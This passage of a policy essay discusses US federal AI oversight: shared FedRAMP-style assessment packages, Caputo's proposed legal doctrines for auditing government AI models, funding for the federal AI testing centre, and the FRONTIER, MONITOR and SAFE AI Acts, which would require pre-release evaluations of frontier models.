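When twenty agencies buy the same model to summarise files, each has to describe it, test it and assess its risks. FedRAMP already avoids some of this repetition in security reviews by letting agencies share one package of evidence while each makes its own decision. A shared AI package could hold the vendor's documentation, test results on common tasks and a list of known weaknesses. Each agency would add tests on its own cases.

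Caputo wants a consistent format across government, so that agencies can compare systems and learn from one another. If 60 of the 110 days go to work that is common to all agencies, doing that work once would cut the total for twenty agencies from 2,200 days to 1,060.

But a shared assessment package would have missed the known failures. An assessor of Robodebt's software would have confirmed that it divided annual income by 26 correctly, and only a comparison with real payslips would have exposed the false debts. Agencies would still have to do their own tests, and an overworked office might treat the package as the whole review. An error in the package would also reach every agency at once.

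Caputo suggests that CAISI or a similar body could decide which evaluations each kind of system needs. The work would suit CAISI's staff, but they would have less time to test frontier models unless Congress funded the work separately.

The Federation of American Scientists based its plan for outside checks of the NSA's assessments on FedRAMP, so government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. The research centres already work under Defense Department contracts, so they could help evaluators fairly quickly, but a developer could still refuse to take part.

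### From approval to audit

OMB requires most of its detailed paperwork before an AI system launches. Caputo wants the law to keep applying to a system for as long as an agency uses it, and proposes three legal doctrines to do this.

He calls the first a Model and System Dossier. It would join the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons a judge examines when someone challenges a decision. Much of the dossier would resemble OMB's impact assessment. It would also record deliberate attempts to make the system fail, every later change to the system, and any information the vendor refuses to disclose. It would cover whether human reviewers actually use their discretion or simply accept the model's recommendations.

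The bigger difference is that people could base a legal challenge to a decision on a gap in the dossier, but not on a gap in an assessment written under M-25-21.

Caputo's second doctrine, the material-model-change trigger, would determine when a model update needs new procedure. He would look at whether the update changes the outcomes, the factors behind them, the effect on different groups or the model's basic design.

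In a hypothetical example, the agency that hears disability appeals now uses a model to recommend which ones to grant. The agency keeps 1,000 old appeals as a fixed test, and 200 of them are mainly about mental illness. The current version recommends granting 500 appeals, including 100 of the mental illness cases. The vendor's update also recommends granting 500, but only 70 of those are mental illness cases. Anyone who looked only at the total would approve the update, although the share of mental illness cases recommended for granting has fallen from 50 per cent to 35.

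That drop would very probably be material. The agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice of the change and explain its expected effect, but would not need a full round of public comment. If the update had instead changed three recommendations out of 1,000 and made the system faster, an entry in the change log would be enough.

The third doctrine, deference to audit, would apply if a claimant with depression then sued. A judge would first ask whether the agency had properly tested and monitored the model and obtained independent verification. If it had, the judge would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable. The claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, for example that the agency had never compared results by type of illness, but not by arguing that AI in general is untrustworthy.

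Even when a claim succeeded, Caputo would often let decisions influenced by the model stand while the agency fixed the problem, unless the model had systematically rejected eligible people.

Parts of this would be hard to carry out. Caputo suggests checking whether an update has changed a model's reasoning by comparing the activity inside its neural network before and after. An agency that rents a closed model can't see that activity. It would have to change one fact at a time in its test files and check whether the model's recommendation changes, which is slower and less complete.

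The legal basis is also uncertain. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that judges can't require public comment on changes to an agency's interpretation of its rules when the statute doesn't require it. Caputo replies that an update that materially alters the standard for a benefit amends the rule itself. But a judge might conclude that the update only changed how the model weighs evidence. A new statute would therefore be a safer basis than a new doctrine.

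The framework would not make the first launch much easier, since the agency would still have to write the dossier, run the tests and find an independent auditor. It would reduce the work for later updates, most of which might need only a test and a log entry.

Government also has too few auditors. Caputo proposes combining audit units inside agencies, outside checks by GAO and inspectors general, and a central office for the highest-stakes systems. He warns that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the team they audit, and that the outside bodies would need more technical staff.

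Caputo's proposal would have been more likely to catch the Dutch childcare model than MiDAS or Robodebt. An honest dossier would have listed nationality among the model's data and compared results between groups. The proposal might have missed the other two because its rules, like OMB's, apply only to AI.

Even good monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, so an agency should still test an AI system before using it if a wrong decision could stop somebody's income.

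These doctrines would not give CAISSI access to any model, but they might make the critics' claim that using AI builds skill more plausible. Audit unit staff would test models as their main job, and an agency would have a legal reason to keep paying for that work.

### An exemption for the testers

OMB could add one sentence to its memorandum exempting any test that a federal body runs to measure a model's capabilities or safeguards, including the use of one model to grade another. The exemption should not cover a tool that ranks CAISI's job applicants. OMB's minimum practices almost never apply to testing, so the change would mostly save lawyers' time.

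The exemption should also leave security checks in place, but security officials could speed them up. They could approve one isolated network for testing and let evaluators bring new models into it without a fresh authorisation each time. A standing contract for computing power would let staff order more without starting a new procurement process.

More money and easier hiring would help CAISSI more. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice its 2026 appropriation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

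Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, thought $20 million was "insufficient". He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both because he didn't yet know the right figures. Transformer also attributes the lower sum to a House rule that stops such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

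If Congress put the centre into law, an administration would find it harder to abolish, and the centre might recruit more easily. The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department is one candidate, because it has national security facilities and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

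None of these measures would have stopped MiDAS or Robodebt, but they address weak oversight without waiting for skill to spread from other agencies. Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the House bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, only a little better. Developers could still refuse to take part, and officials could still ignore the evaluators' findings.

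### Duties on developers

Congress could also narrow the gap between government and developers by requiring more of developers. This wouldn't speed up a benefits agency, but it could give evaluators legal powers that they can't get by learning to use AI.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, leads the revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act comes from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

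| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft | Approved by a House committee |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards | None |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | The existing testing centre |
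| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The SAFE AI Act would affect evaluators most, because they would test models before internal use as well as before release. If the Act had been in force in February 2026, government staff would have examined Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic's employees began using it.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could well cover a case like Hugging Face's. The sponsors also want civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

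A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the centre track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

A right to test models is of little use to the government without enough evaluators. In comments on another plan for approval before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose one evaluation takes eight people two months, and each evaluator costs $250,000 a year. If five developers each release three models a year, the government needs 20 evaluators, at a cost of $5 million. If it must also test a new internal version from each developer every month, the total rises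 to 75 tests a year. That would require 100 evaluators and cost $25 million, more than the House bill would authorise for the whole centre.

Private verifiers could take on some of that work, as they would under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real results, according to Capitol Releases. But a developer that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers.

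Government evaluators would be independent of the developers but not of the president, as the removal of CAISSI's director and the halt to its reports showed. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Licensing would also give officials a regular way to punish a company they dislike, so the law should require them to give reasons for their decisions and let the company appeal. Congress could also protect the evaluators by requiring them to send their findings to its committees and publish a version without the dangerous details.

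Support for these bills depends heavily on whether they override state law. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act together in July, aiming to set uniform national standards. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the draft it was based on the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. That should please Democrats, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

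None of the three bills has become law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January, including the one for the testing centre, lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Maria Cantwell will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where she is now the senior Democrat. She favours a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

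Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its duties might come late. They would begin 18 months after it became law, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately.
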